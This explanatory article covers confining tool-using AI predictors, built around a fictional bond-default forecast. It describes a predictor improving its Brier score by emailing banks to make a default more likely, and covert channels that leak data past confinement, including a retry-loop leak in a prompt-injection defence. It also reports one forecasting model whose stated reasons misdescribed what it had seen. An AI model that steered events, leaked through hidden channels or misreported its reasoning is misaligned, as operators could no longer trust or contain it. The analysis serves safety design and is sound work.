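# Restricting predictive AI systems to read-only, sandboxed and allowlisted tools

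## What a predictor uses tools for, and why their use needs limits

A predictive AI system, or predictor, is a trained model that takes a question with some context and returns a probability. *The Case for Scientist AI*, an essay from LawZero, the nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, gives the example of a predictor that receives the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns 0.05. A predictor looks like one of the safer systems to build because its only output is a number between 0 and 1, which gives it few ways to do harm.

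In practice, few predictors work without tools. A model's training data stop at some date, so they don't include last week's news or last quarter's accounts, and a program handles long calculations better than a language model does. Developers therefore connect predictors to search engines, databases and environments that run code. A tool call is a request that the system sends to a program or service outside the model while working on a question. Some tool calls have side effects, meaning that they change something outside the predictor besides returning a result. For example, a call can send an email, overwrite a record or place an order. Restricting a predictor to read-only, sandboxed and allowlisted tools is an attempt to prevent side effects while still letting it get information.

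Tarn Shipping, a fictional company, must pay its bondholders $18 million in interest on 15 March 2027. In December 2026, an investor asks a predictor for the probability that Tarn will miss the payment. The predictor has three tools: a database of company filings, an environment for running Python programs, and web search.

### How to score a probability

Suppose the predictor's answer is 0.2. Once March has passed, the investor can grade it with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

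(p − y)²

If Tarn pays, the score is (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. If Tarn misses the payment, it is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier, who published the score in 1950, with being the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play. The name for that property is propriety. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the probability is q can do no better, on average, than to report q. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough to show this. The expected score of reporting p while believing q is

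q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is zero exactly when p equals q. With q = 0.2, an honest report has an expected score of 0.16. Reporting 0.1 raises it to 0.17, and reporting 0.5 raises it to 0.25. The absolute error, |p − y|, does not reward honest reports, though it looks just as reasonable as a score. Its expected value at q = 0.2 is 0.2 + 0.6p, which is lowest at p = 0, so a forecaster who believes the chance of default is 0.2 does best by reporting zero.

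Because such rules are proper, Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe them as encouraging forecasters to be careful and honest. Propriety also makes the rules useful as training losses. A model that minimizes a strictly proper score over enough data moves towards the true probabilities, at least if it can represent them. The leftover term q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the event is, and honest forecasting can't remove it.

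### From question to answer through tool calls

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of forecasting systems built on large language models, describes them all using one scheme. The system starts with a state containing the question and the information available at that date. It then repeatedly picks an action, receives the result and updates the state. The actions include retrieval, tool calls, writing to memory, delegating work and stopping. After the last cycle, the system produces its forecast from the final state. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), most forecasting agents use some version of a loop called ReAct (short for reason, then act), in which search results accumulate in the model's context.

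For Tarn Shipping the loop might run like this:

1. The system queries the filings database for the latest quarterly report. The report shows $40 million in cash at the end of September, with about $5 million more going out each month than coming in.
2. It runs a few lines of Python to project the cash to 15 March. Five and a half months at $5 million use up $27.5 million, which leaves $12.5 million, or $5.5 million less than the interest due.
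3. It searches the web for "Tarn Shipping new credit line" and finds a trade-press article reporting that two banks are close to agreeing a loan.
4. It answers 0.2.

The system wrote the query in step 3 only after finding the shortfall in step 2. If the cash balance had been healthier, it would have looked up something else or answered immediately. Real loops can also be much longer. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of replayable environments for testing and training forecasting agents, gives its main tool-using runs a budget of 120 rounds of tool use and 400 calls per forecast, so nobody is going to read the calls one by one.

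Web search can improve a predictor's forecasts. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* cites work from 2024 in which language models approached human-level forecasting once they had web search. There is also a case for the Python environment. *Are Foundation Models Useful for Bankruptcy Prediction?* (2025) tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on corporate defaults, a task close to the Tarn question, and found that its stated probabilities were poorly calibrated and clustered on a limited set of values. Llama 3.3 is now an old model, but a statistical model fitted in Python does not depend on any language model's intuition about numbers.

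### What a score on the answer leaves open

One run of the loop can be written as a sequence c₁, r₁, c₂, r₂, …, p, where each call c is followed by its result r, and p is the final probability. The Brier score depends only on p and the outcome y, so any two runs on the same question that end in 0.2 get the same score, whatever calls they made.

The system could reach 0.2 through the sequence above, or it could make forty searches, several of them for Tarn's finance director by name. If it has an email tool, it could also write to the two banks to ask whether they know about the shortfall, and get a helpful reply. If Tarn pays in March, all three runs score 0.04, because the score depends only on the forecast and the outcome.

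Developers of search agents have already met this gap, mostly as a problem of wasted effort. According to *ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), they train these agents almost entirely on whether the final answer is correct. A common method, GRPO, samples several runs on the same question and reinforces the ones that beat the group's average. When every run gets the same reward, none beats the average and the group contributes nothing to training, even if one run searched carefully and another found the answer by luck after many detours. ARBOR adds a reward based on written criteria for good searching, which made up to 42% of these groups useful for training. A Brier loss produces fewer exact ties than a right-or-wrong grade, because forecasts of 0.20 and 0.21 score differently, but that difference doesn't show whether the banks got an email.

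Training a model only on outcomes can also affect its intermediate steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded models only for their final verdict on a piece of work, and found that they also got better at locating the first faulty step in it. On a benchmark of agent tasks, the improvement was between 2.5 and 5.4 points, depending on the model. The gains were smaller and less even than in mathematics, which the paper attributes to agents often failing through missing actions or thin evidence, with no single step that is plainly wrong. Outcome training therefore does influence a predictor's tool calls, but only through their effect on the answer. It somewhat discourages calls that bring in bad evidence, but it does not discourage a call that brings in good evidence and alarms a bank.

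Process rewards do not by themselves discourage side effects, because developers choose them to improve answers. *SearchArt* (2026) rewards well-formed tool calls and runs that are neither too short nor too long. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) scores forecasting agents on five dimensions that do not depend on the event's outcome, to reduce faults such as overstated evidence and unsupported updates. ARBOR admits a new criterion only if scores under it correlate with correct answers, so it would reject "do not write to strangers" unless following that rule also improved accuracy. A developer could add a separate penalty for side effects, but would first have to list them and find a way to detect them, which is probably harder than removing the tool.

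A harmful call can also improve the predictor's score. Propriety compares different reports about a fixed q, but tool calls with side effects can change q. Suppose the email frightens the banks, they drop the loan, and the chance of a missed payment rises from 20% to 95%. The predictor reports its honest estimate either way, but its expected Brier score, q(1 − q), improves from 0.16 to 0.0475 (lower is better). A scoring rule that rewards honest reports therefore also rewards making outcomes more predictable when the system can influence them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) raises this worry about any question-answering system that maximizes the long-term accuracy of its predictions. The incentive disappears if every training question had resolved before the run began, since no call can then affect the outcome. Even then, the loss doesn't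 account for anything else the calls do.

### Scientist AI and the oracles before it

The same paper, published in February 2025, contains the main proposal for a predictor that is not an agent, which Bengio and colleagues call Scientist AI. It has two parts. The world model generates theories that explain a set of observations, and the inference machine takes a question X and a candidate answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X.

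The safety argument depends on an account of what makes something an agent. Bengio and colleagues name three "pillars of agency", which are all matters of degree. Affordances are the range of actions open to a system and its freedom to change the world with them. A person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent they are. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained on log likelihood, a strictly proper score, is not, but doubling the weight on one class gives it a preference. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it.

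On this account, a system needs intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness to pose the dangers of an AI that escapes human control, and removing any one of them would deal with most of those dangers. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence. Its training is supposed to prevent goal-directedness, and tight limits on its affordances are a second line of defence. Its only "actions" are probability estimates, and it has little room to misuse them because each query has a single correct probability given the data and the prior, and training pushes its answers towards that number.

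Tools put that claim in doubt, because a query may have one correct probability but no single correct next search. Dozens of searches could be about equally informative about Tarn, and choosing among them is the kind of freedom the design was meant to remove. The loop also brings back a kind of memory. Bengio and colleagues explain that somebody could turn Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its own outputs and new observations into the next query. A tool loop does this at every step. The loop lasts for only one question, and the system can discard everything afterwards, so it falls well short of a persistent agent with plans for next month. But the mechanism is the same, and 400 calls are enough for a fairly long plan.

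The 2025 paper warns that internet access greatly widens an AI's possible influence, and that even a system on an isolated computer can act through the people who operate it. Its successor, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), permits tool use under stated conditions. Tool calls are orchestrated by a scaffold, which is ordinary program code around the predictor that people can inspect. The paper leaves the full design of such a system for later work.

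Scientist AI is related to an older idea, the Oracle AI, which Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom defined in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that even a perfectly confined oracle affects the world through its answers. In their toy model, investors and customers react to an oracle's profit forecasts for 26 fictional companies, so that each company's profit is 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 makes 7.8 if the oracle forecasts 6. They proposed rewarding the oracle only when nobody can read its answer.

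Much of the oracle literature is about how to contain a finished superintelligence that may have goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues instead want to train Scientist AI so that it never acquires preferences. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) nonetheless treats Scientist AI as a prominent member of the oracle family, and repeats the 2012 warning that isolation is not much of a guarantee if the system inside is misaligned. Both designs mainly have to deal with the effects of the system's answers on the world. A predictor with tools can also affect the world through its tool calls, before anyone has read its answer.

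### Four restrictions on tools

The means of narrowing that second way out come from ordinary computer security, and all of them are older than language models.

Read-only access lets a system retrieve stored data but not change it. In the Tarn case, the system's account on the filings database can look up the quarterly report but cannot edit, add or delete reports.

Code execution without a network means that the predictor's programs run in a sandbox, which isolates them from the rest of the machine and from all other computers. The Python code can still find the $5.5 million shortfall, but it cannot send the figure to anyone.

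A fixed allowlist is a list of permitted tools, commands or addresses that people draw up beforehand. Everything else is refused. If the list contains only the filings database, the Python environment and one search service, the predictor has no email tool for writing to the banks.

In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and grants a specific right to use it. (AI researchers usually use the word to mean what a model is able to do.) The system might receive only a token for reading Tarn's filings. Without a token for another company's records, it has no valid way to request them.

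The filings database and the Python environment fit these definitions fairly easily. Web search is harder to classify. It is a form of reading, and a sensible allowlist for this question would probably include it, but it also sends information out. The query "Tarn Shipping new credit line" goes to a search company's computers, and the publisher of the trade-press article can see that someone has opened it. These are residual channels, meaning paths by which the predictor can still affect the world after the restrictions are in place. One such query is harmless, but several hundred in the week before an interest payment, each from a different nervous investor's system, would reveal that investors are worried about Tarn.

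## Stating what the restrictions are supposed to guarantee

A company that describes its predictor's tools as safe could be promising quite different things. It helps to keep three guarantees apart, each stronger than the one before it:

1. The data guarantee: no tool call changes protected data.
2. The visibility guarantee: outsiders see nothing of what the predictor does, except through channels that its operator has declared in advance.
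3. The influence guarantee: no tool call affects people or the event that the predictor is forecasting.

If tool calls have no effect on people, people cannot be seeing them, so the influence guarantee includes the visibility guarantee. The visibility guarantee includes the data guarantee for any data that outsiders can read, because outsiders could see an edit.

### A database that keeps a log

Suppose the filings database contains only an access log and a table that gives Tarn's cash as $40 million. Whenever an account reads the table, the database adds the time and the account's name to the log. The predictor's account has permission only to read the table.

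The predictor reads the table 30 times in one evening. Afterwards the table still shows $40 million, so the data guarantee holds. But the log is 30 lines longer. If the firm that runs the database lets its sales staff browse the log, they can see that an investor has suddenly become interested in Tarn, and the visibility guarantee fails. This can happen even though the permissions were set correctly, because the database itself writes to the log when it answers a read request.

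The operator could declare the log as a channel by stating in its documentation that the database firm can see every read. The visibility guarantee would then hold, although the system itself hasn't changed. The influence guarantee would still fail, because declaring a channel only helps people know where to look for effects. It wouldn't stop a salesperson from mentioning the sudden interest to a friend at one of Tarn's banks.

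### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. Access controls can stop the program from accessing the customer's other files, but they don't stop it from passing the confidential data to the program's owner. Lampson defined the confinement problem as constraining a running program so that it cannot transmit information to anyone except its caller.

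Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing to a file that the owner can open or sending the owner a message. A program can also leak data less obviously, by encoding it in the bill for its services or by varying its load on the machine so that another program can detect the changes in speed.

A confined program can leak data using only permission to read files. Many systems refuse to let one program write to a file while another has it open for reading. The confined program can therefore open a file to send a 1 or leave it closed to send a 0, and the owner's program reads the bit by trying to write to the same file and checking for an error. With two more files to keep the sender and receiver synchronized, the confined program can transmit any number of bits without changing any file. Lampson's remedy was to switch the confined program to a private copy as soon as another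 program tries to write to the file, so the write succeeds whether or not the confined program was reading the file.

Lampson also looked for rules sufficient to confine any program. The simplest is total isolation, under which a program keeps no memory between uses and calls no other program, and so cannot leak. Lampson considered this impractical, since even routine requests to the operating system count as calls. A more workable rule is that every program a confined program calls must be either trusted or also confined. A filings database on the investor's own server could meet that condition, but a commercial search engine, which keeps records and serves other customers, could not. Lampson proposed letting the caller decide what goes into any channels that have to stay open. If that takes too many resources, the system can at least limit how much information those channels carry.

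### Noninterference

Lampson worked from examples, but Goguen and Meseguer (1982) gave a general definition in *Security Policies and Security Models*. One group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. They had secrecy in mind, but the definition suits a predictor equally well. If an outsider's view of a system is the same whatever the predictor does, the outsider learns nothing about the predictor, and the predictor has no effect on the outsider through that system.

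To make this exact, they treat the system as a state machine. It begins in a starting state s₀, each command from a user may move it to a new state, and a fixed rule determines what each user sees in each state. Let w be any sequence of commands from any mixture of users, and let P(w) be the same sequence with the predictor's commands deleted. The predictor does not interfere with an outsider if, for every w,

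view(s₀, w) = view(s₀, P(w))

where view(s₀, w) is what the outsider sees after the system has started in s₀ and carried out w. If the predictor is the only user giving commands, deleting them leaves an empty sequence, so every sequence of calls must look to the outsider like no calls at all. It follows that any two call sequences α and β must look the same:

view(s₀, α) = view(s₀, β)

If other people are using the system too, their commands stay in place on both sides of the equation.

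A two-state example is enough to show how the test works. Suppose the access log is just a single light that outsiders can see. The light is off at first, and it turns on and stays on once somebody reads Tarn's filings. The predictor has only one command, "read".

| Predictor's calls | Light afterwards |
|---|---|
| none | off |
| read | on |
| read, read | on |

The first two rows differ, so the predictor interferes with anyone who can see the light. One fix is to hide the light, but that works only for people who can't see it, and the database's administrator probably still can. The other is to disconnect the light, so that "read" leaves the system's state unchanged. All three rows then show "off" for every observer.

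A real system allows infinitely many call sequences, but nobody has to test each one. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) proves a version of the unwinding theorem, which reduces the problem to checking single calls. Roughly, if no single call by a predictor moves the system into a state that the outsider could tell apart from the previous one, immediately or later, then no sequence of calls does either.

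Rushby also shows when ordinary permissions are enough to give noninterference. The main condition is that outsiders must not be able to observe anything the predictor can alter. The theorem also requires that a user's commands change only what that user has permission to alter. A read-only account meets the first condition on paper, because it has no permission to alter anything. But it violates the second if its reads are logged, because each read adds a line to a log that the reader has no permission to write to. Rushby describes a similar gap in the Bell–La Padula model, an influential early account of military computer security. The model controlled the flow of information through files but not through its own permission tables, and two of its published rules let information escape through those tables.

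The visibility guarantee is harder to define because it allows declared channels. The predictor's answer has to reach the investor, normally through the scaffold. A definition that forbids any interference between predictor and investor would forbid the answer too, while one that permits interference would also permit secret messages. Rushby reports that Goguen and Meseguer's original method for such cases was incorrect and that Haigh and Young later found a satisfactory one. Their version of the test deletes only those predictor actions that no scaffold action follows. Passing it shows that the predictor can affect the investor only through the scaffold. It doesn't show that the scaffold passes on only a probability, which Rushby treats as a separate problem.

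### The Tarn forecast as a causal diagram

A state machine describes a computer system and the people looking at it. The influence guarantee also covers what those people do next and whether Tarn pays its bondholders, and causal influence diagrams are more useful for describing this. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines them as graphs without loops, in which an arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the second. One node is a decision, at least one is a utility (the quantity the system is optimizing), and the rest are other relevant facts.

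For Tarn, the decision is the predictor's whole strategy for making tool calls. The utility is the accuracy of the forecast, or the Brier score with its sign reversed. Suppose to begin with that the answer stays sealed until after 15 March. Two routes then lead from the decision to the utility:

- tool calls → results → answer → accuracy
- tool calls → banks' opinion of Tarn → payment or default → accuracy

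Tarn's September accounts affect the results, the banks' opinion and the payment, but the predictor cannot affect those accounts. The predictor's answer is strictly speaking a second decision, and Everitt and colleagues' theorems cover only diagrams with a single decision. A standard way around this is to fix the rule for the later decision. Here the rule is that the predictor reports honestly, so its answer becomes an ordinary node rather than a decision.

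Everitt and colleagues say that a system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if controlling that variable is a means to higher utility. More exactly, consider only the effect that the decision has on utility by way of the variable, and hold everything else as it was. The incentive exists if, under every optimal strategy, the choice of decision would still make a difference to expected utility. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on a variable X if and only if it contains a directed path

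decision → … → X → … → utility

If there is no path, there is no incentive. A path shows only that the incentive is possible, because it may not arise for particular numerical values.

In the Tarn diagram, all four intermediate nodes lie on such a path. Incentives on the results and the answer are welcome, because acting on them amounts to searching well. The incentives on the banks' opinion and the payment are unwelcome, because a predictor can improve its score by making a default more certain. If the restrictions remove the arrow from tool calls to the banks' opinion, neither the banks' opinion nor the payment is downstream of the tool calls any more, so both unwelcome incentives disappear while those on the results and the answer remain.

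The result holds whatever the predictor's goals are. Everitt and colleagues' proof applies to any strategy, because if no path leads from the decision to X, then X has the same value whichever decision the system makes. Even a predictor that aimed to harm Tarn and gave no weight to its score could not reach the banks through its tool calls.

The restrictions are meant to cut the path from the system's decision to X, whereas changing what the system is rewarded for removes incentives by cutting the path between X and the utility. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a program that chooses posts to show a user and earns a reward for each click. It has an incentive to change the user's opinions, since people with stronger emotions may be easier to predict. That incentive disappears if the reward is instead based on the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences.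 The posts may still change the user's opinions, but the definition of an incentive deliberately ignores such side effects. Changing the reward also works only if the system is really pursuing the reward its designers wrote down. Cutting the path from the decision to X deals with both the side effects and the possibility that the system is pursuing a different goal.

The restrictions on tools do not touch the answer, however. Once the investor opens it before 15 March, the diagram gains another route:

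- tool calls → results → answer → investor's trades → banks' opinion → payment or default → accuracy

The tool calls can again affect the banks' opinion and the payment, so both incentives are possible. Even if the predictor reports every probability honestly, it can affect the market by choosing whether to make another search. Suppose the investor will sell Tarn's bonds on any forecast above 0.3. Without another search, the predictor would answer 0.2 and the investor would keep them. One more search would move the honest answer to either 0 or 0.4, with equal probability. The average is still 0.2, as it must be for an honest forecaster, but there is now a one-in-two chance of a sale.

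Bengio and colleagues leave this route open in their design for Scientist AI and rely on training instead. Their predictor may estimate what would happen if a particular answer were public, but those consequences never influence which predictor the training process selects. Sometimes more than one answer would prove accurate once published. For example, a forecast of 0.2 might be accurate because it keeps the banks calm, and a forecast of 0.9 because it scares them into causing the event. The scaffold chooses between such answers using written criteria that people can audit. These measures act on the predictor's incentives, so they depend on the training having worked, unlike a missing arrow in a causal diagram.

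### What every proof assumes

Erasing an arrow from a diagram must be justified by how the software works, because the erasure doesn't remove the connection the arrow represents. The justification is usually an argument like Goguen and Meseguer's, and any such argument rests on three assumptions.

The guarantee assumes, among other things, that the code enforcing the restrictions is correct. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) are unusually explicit about this in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*. Their system makes an AI agent write its tool calls as programs, and a compiler rejects any program that uses a resource without permission or has side effects where the rules forbid them. They assume that the agent's model may be working for an attacker, but they have to trust the compiler, the library through which programs reach files and networks, the software that runs the programs,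 and any local language model that handles classified text. A mistake in any of these could undo the guarantee. Developers can reduce the amount of code they have to trust by proving parts of it correct, but they can't eliminate it.

Another assumption is that each tool's description covers everything the tool does. Odersky and colleagues call their version capability completeness, which requires the permissions to govern every effect that matters for safety, except those the system contains while programs run. *PACE* (2026) checks an agent's tool calls against permissions. Its guarantee that every effect of a call is authorized also holds only if the tool's written description covers what the tool really does, and the paper states that its checks do not establish noninterference. The access log is an effect that such descriptions easily miss, because whoever writes the entry for "read filing"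 is thinking about the filing. More detailed rules can make this harder. *SPA* (2026) notes that systems with richer policies can express constraints that simple security labels cannot, but their guarantees then depend on people writing each tool's policy correctly and completely.

The last assumption is that no channel runs outside the model. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found such a channel in CaMeL, a leading defence against text that tricks an agent into following an attacker's instructions. CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks calls that would send secrets to the wrong place. The tracking happens inside an interpreter, but an ordinary Python loop outside it retries failed attempts. Whether CaMeL blocks an attempt can depend on the secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit, and the loop lets an attacker repeat this until they have the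 whole secret.

Garby and colleagues responded by proving noninterference theorems about the program that calls their language model, and they checked the proofs by computer. They state that their guarantee does not cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes, a limit common to almost all such results. The guarantee also covers only the flow of information under the labels and policies that programmers supply, so some attacks can still succeed against a system that satisfies the theorem. Attacks on their own system succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs on a set of banking tasks.

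No method guarantees that a list of channels is complete. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system, and said his examples covered only the possibilities he had thought of. Goguen and Meseguer noted that users presumably also get information from outside the system, and left that out of their model. This problem affects the influence guarantee most, because its diagram has to include people. Everitt and colleagues accept that their method requires knowing the causal relationships, but add that these often follow from how designers built the system. The arrow from a tool call to a database does follow from the design, but the arrow from a search company's records to a banker's opinion depends on who reads those records and whom they talk to.

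In practice, an operator can hope to prove the influence guarantee only for tools whose calls reach nobody, such as a calculation in a sandbox with no network or a search of a local copy. For live web search, the operator can prove at most that the queries go to only one company, and must then argue that sending them there has little effect.

### The objection that containment is undecidable

Some computer scientists think that the whole project runs into a mathematical barrier. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that strict containment of a superintelligent machine is impossible in principle. Their proof starts from the halting problem. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no general procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. The argument goes as follows:

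1. Suppose there were a checker that could always tell whether running a given program on a given input would harm people.
2. Take any program T with any input, and write a new program that first runs T and then carries out an operation called HarmHumans.
3. Running T hurts nobody, because it is a computation isolated from the world. The new program therefore does harm exactly when T stops.
4. The checker could then tell us whether T stops, for any T. Since that is impossible, there is no such checker.

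The proof is valid, but it concerns a checker that has to judge arbitrary programs, including ones that can use a harmful operation. Alfonseca and colleagues explicitly assume that the machine's language contains at least one operation that harms humans. Without that operation, step 2 fails because there is nothing to put after T. The remaining programs are all like T, and step 3 relies on such programs being harmless. It is still impossible to tell in general whether they stop, but preventing harm doesn't require knowing this.

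Restricting a predictor's tools takes this second approach. An operator who gives the predictor a read-only database account does not have to work out whether it will ever try to delete a record, because the database will reject the attempt. Lampson made the same point in 1973, when he described confinement as a constraint that somebody places on a program when it runs, rather than a property of the program itself. He aimed to confine any program, but did not promise that every program would still work when confined.

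The main disagreement between the two sides is over that missing promise. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if a control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. A read-only account doesn't meet that definition, because it also blocks harmless edits. They consider restricted classes of programs, and mention that engineers verify such programs for uses like train scheduling. But they reject the approach for superintelligence because, they say, a machine for tackling epidemics or climate change needs powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. This is a claim about usefulness, not computability. It may well be right for a machine that has to act in the world, but it is much weaker for one that estimates the chance of a missed bond payment. People can measure how much accuracy such a predictor loses without live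 tools.

In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) apply a newer version of the objection to language models with tools. They model an agent that repeatedly asks a general-purpose computer to run a program, reads the output and decides what to run next. One such agent first runs some program p and, if p stops, asks for a dangerous program q. Predicting whether this agent will ever ask for q means predicting whether p stops, which no algorithm can do for every program. Limiting memory and running time makes the question decidable but PSPACE-complete, so in practice no known method can handle large cases. They conclude that allowlists, among other measures, can give only imperfect safety.

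In their model, a run counts as unsafe as soon as the agent requests a dangerous program, and whether a program is dangerous depends only on the function it computes. That is reasonable for an agent whose programs can reach the rest of the world. It fits a sandbox less well, because the harm a program can do there depends mainly on what it can reach. A program that encrypts every file it finds would do serious damage on a bank's server, but in a sandbox that contains only a temporary copy of Tarn's accounts, it would spoil just one forecast. The result does count against an allowlist that includes a general Python environment with network access, because such a list barely restricts what the agent can do.

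Franco and Gershenson also show that agents which are safe separately can be unsafe together, and something similar can happen with tools. If no permitted call changes what outsiders see, then no combination of calls does, by the same step-by-step reasoning as in Rushby's theorem. A declared channel removes that assurance. Reading a confidential loan document and searching the web may each be harmless, but a predictor that does both can put the loan's terms into a search query. An operator who has approved each tool individually still has to examine the combinations that end in a declared channel.

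Undecidability also remains a problem for the predictor's output. If the output can include a program that someone later runs on an ordinary computer, no general test can determine whether that program is harmful. A predictor that is allowed to return only a probability avoids this problem, although the investor can still act on the number.

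## Deciding which component issues tool calls and how it is trained

In the Tarn example, the system wrote its own search queries as it went along. Ordinary program code could instead fetch the documents before the predictor starts, or a second model could do the searching. The choice affects how much people can check and determines which component could learn during training to influence events.

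### Retrieval by a fixed rule

In the simplest arrangement, the scaffold fetches documents using a rule that people wrote in advance, and the predictor only reads them. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) built a forecasting system of this kind in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. A program converts the question and stored news passages into lists of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. It then gives the forecasting model the passages most relevant to the question. As a precaution, the program uses only articles from at least a month before the question's resolution date.

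People can check nearly everything about such a search, because they can read the rule before anyone uses it and get the same passages by running it again on the same collection. Nothing the predictor has learned affects the query, so the predictor cannot put the terms of a confidential loan into it.

The drawback is that a fixed rule doesn't use earlier results to choose the next query. The query "Tarn Shipping new credit line" made sense only after the calculation had revealed a shortfall. A rule that retrieves articles similar to the original question could easily miss one about two banks and a loan. Developers can add rules, such as always searching for a company's name together with the word "loan", but they have to think of each rule beforehand.

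### A separate learned searcher

A second arrangement uses a separate model for searching. In *s3* (2025), the searcher first uses the question itself as its query. After each batch of results, it selects the useful documents and decides whether to continue. When it stops, another model writes the answer from the selected documents. The searcher's reward is the gain in answer accuracy over simple retrieval by a fixed rule.

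A forecasting version could reward the searcher for lowering the predictor's Brier score. Suppose the predictor gives a 0.4 probability that Tarn will not pay when it reads documents supplied by a fixed rule, and 0.2 when it reads the searcher's documents. If Tarn pays, the score falls from 0.16 to 0.04, so the searcher's reward is 0.12.

This arrangement lets people inspect what passes between the two models, because every query and selected document is readable text. The predictor needs no access to tools. People can also test the two models separately. *AI-SearchPlanner* (2025) trained a search planner to work with an answering model whose weights stayed fixed, and the planner still improved the answers after a larger model took over the answering. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected the articles that a search agent had found before and after training, and gave each set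 to models without tools. Training had improved both searching and forecasting, but it had improved forecasting more. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) also favours separating the two jobs, because it doubts that rewarding correct final answers teaches a model to search well.

The searcher is still a neural network, so the reasons for its choices remain hidden. It can also influence the forecast, because even an honest predictor will give an alarming answer if the searcher passes on only the alarming articles about Tarn.

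### A predictor that chooses its own calls

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a single model both to issue tool calls and to make forecasts. They trained it on 2,113 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket and allowed it up to ten turns per forecast. The instructions tell the model to include its current probability and evidence with every tool call, so the log records how the forecast develops during the search.

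One published log shows both the uses and the limits of this commentary. The question, as of 11 June 2026, was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of that month. A reader of the log can see that the model searched for out-of-date information, namely Trump's position on Iran in the 2024 campaign. The model's stated probability fell from 0.15 to 0.10 over the first few calls, but it eventually submitted 0.20. The question resolved to "no", so the forecast received a good Brier score of 0.04 despite the poor search.

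The commentary can also mislead. When the model requested a Wikipedia page, it attached a note that already described what Wikipedia "confirms", and a filter then blocked the page. The model may have seen an extract in its earlier search results, but the note doesn't mention one. Since training rewards only the final probability, an operator should treat the calls as the record of what the model did, and the stated reasons as model output that also needs checking.

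### The Scientist AI conditions for tool use

In an appendix to *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues consider how their predictor could use tools without becoming an agent. They allow a tool call only under three conditions:

1. The call reduces the approximation error on the current query.
2. Its result enters the predictor solely as information to condition on.
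3. It does not train the predictor to steer the world through its calls.

Approximation error is the distance between the predictor's answer and the exact probability that follows from its prior and its evidence. No real system has enough computing power to work out that exact probability. The Python projection of Tarn's cash fits the first condition well, because the figures were already available and the calculation brings the answer closer to what they imply. A search fits less well, since a new article changes the evidence instead of improving the predictor's use of it. But the appendix explicitly lists search and database lookups as acceptable, so the condition probably only requires that the call make this forecast more accurate.

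Under the second condition, the scaffold must record an imported document as a claim by a source, with details such as the author and date, before the predictor receives it. The article about the loan would become something like "A trade paper reported on 4 December 2026 that two banks were close to lending to Tarn." The predictor then separately assigns its own probability that the banks really are close to lending. Tarn's quarterly report is likewise treated as a claim by Tarn. The output of a program that has actually run counts as a fact, but only about what the program returned for those inputs.

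These three conditions are necessary but not sufficient. An email to the banks could meet all of them if the reply was informative and nobody used the episode for training. Another safeguard would have to stop it, such as an allowlist or the scaffold's own check for predicted harm.

Bengio and colleagues allow a learned component to choose the tool calls, as long as its success is measured only by better predictions and not by effects on the world. This component resembles the separate searcher in *s3*. They leave the full design of a tool-using system for later, and they warn that their analysis no longer applies if developers train the predictor itself on-policy, meaning on runs that it generates, with feedback from the downstream effects.

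### How a score can reward influence

The reason for that warning lies in the term that honest forecasting cannot remove. Suppose that Tarn's loan talks stall in January and the chance of a missed payment becomes 0.5. An honest forecaster's expected Brier score is p(1 − p), which is now 0.25. At p = 0.9 it would be only 0.09. There are two ways to get there:

- **Information.** An article reveals whether Tarn has a second lender. Depending on the answer, the chance of a missed payment is 0.9 or 0.1, and beforehand the two are equally likely. The expected score is 0.09 in both cases.
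- **Influence.** An email to the banks raises the chance of a missed payment to 0.9. The expected score is again 0.09, although the predictor knows no more than before about how Tarn would have fared without the email.

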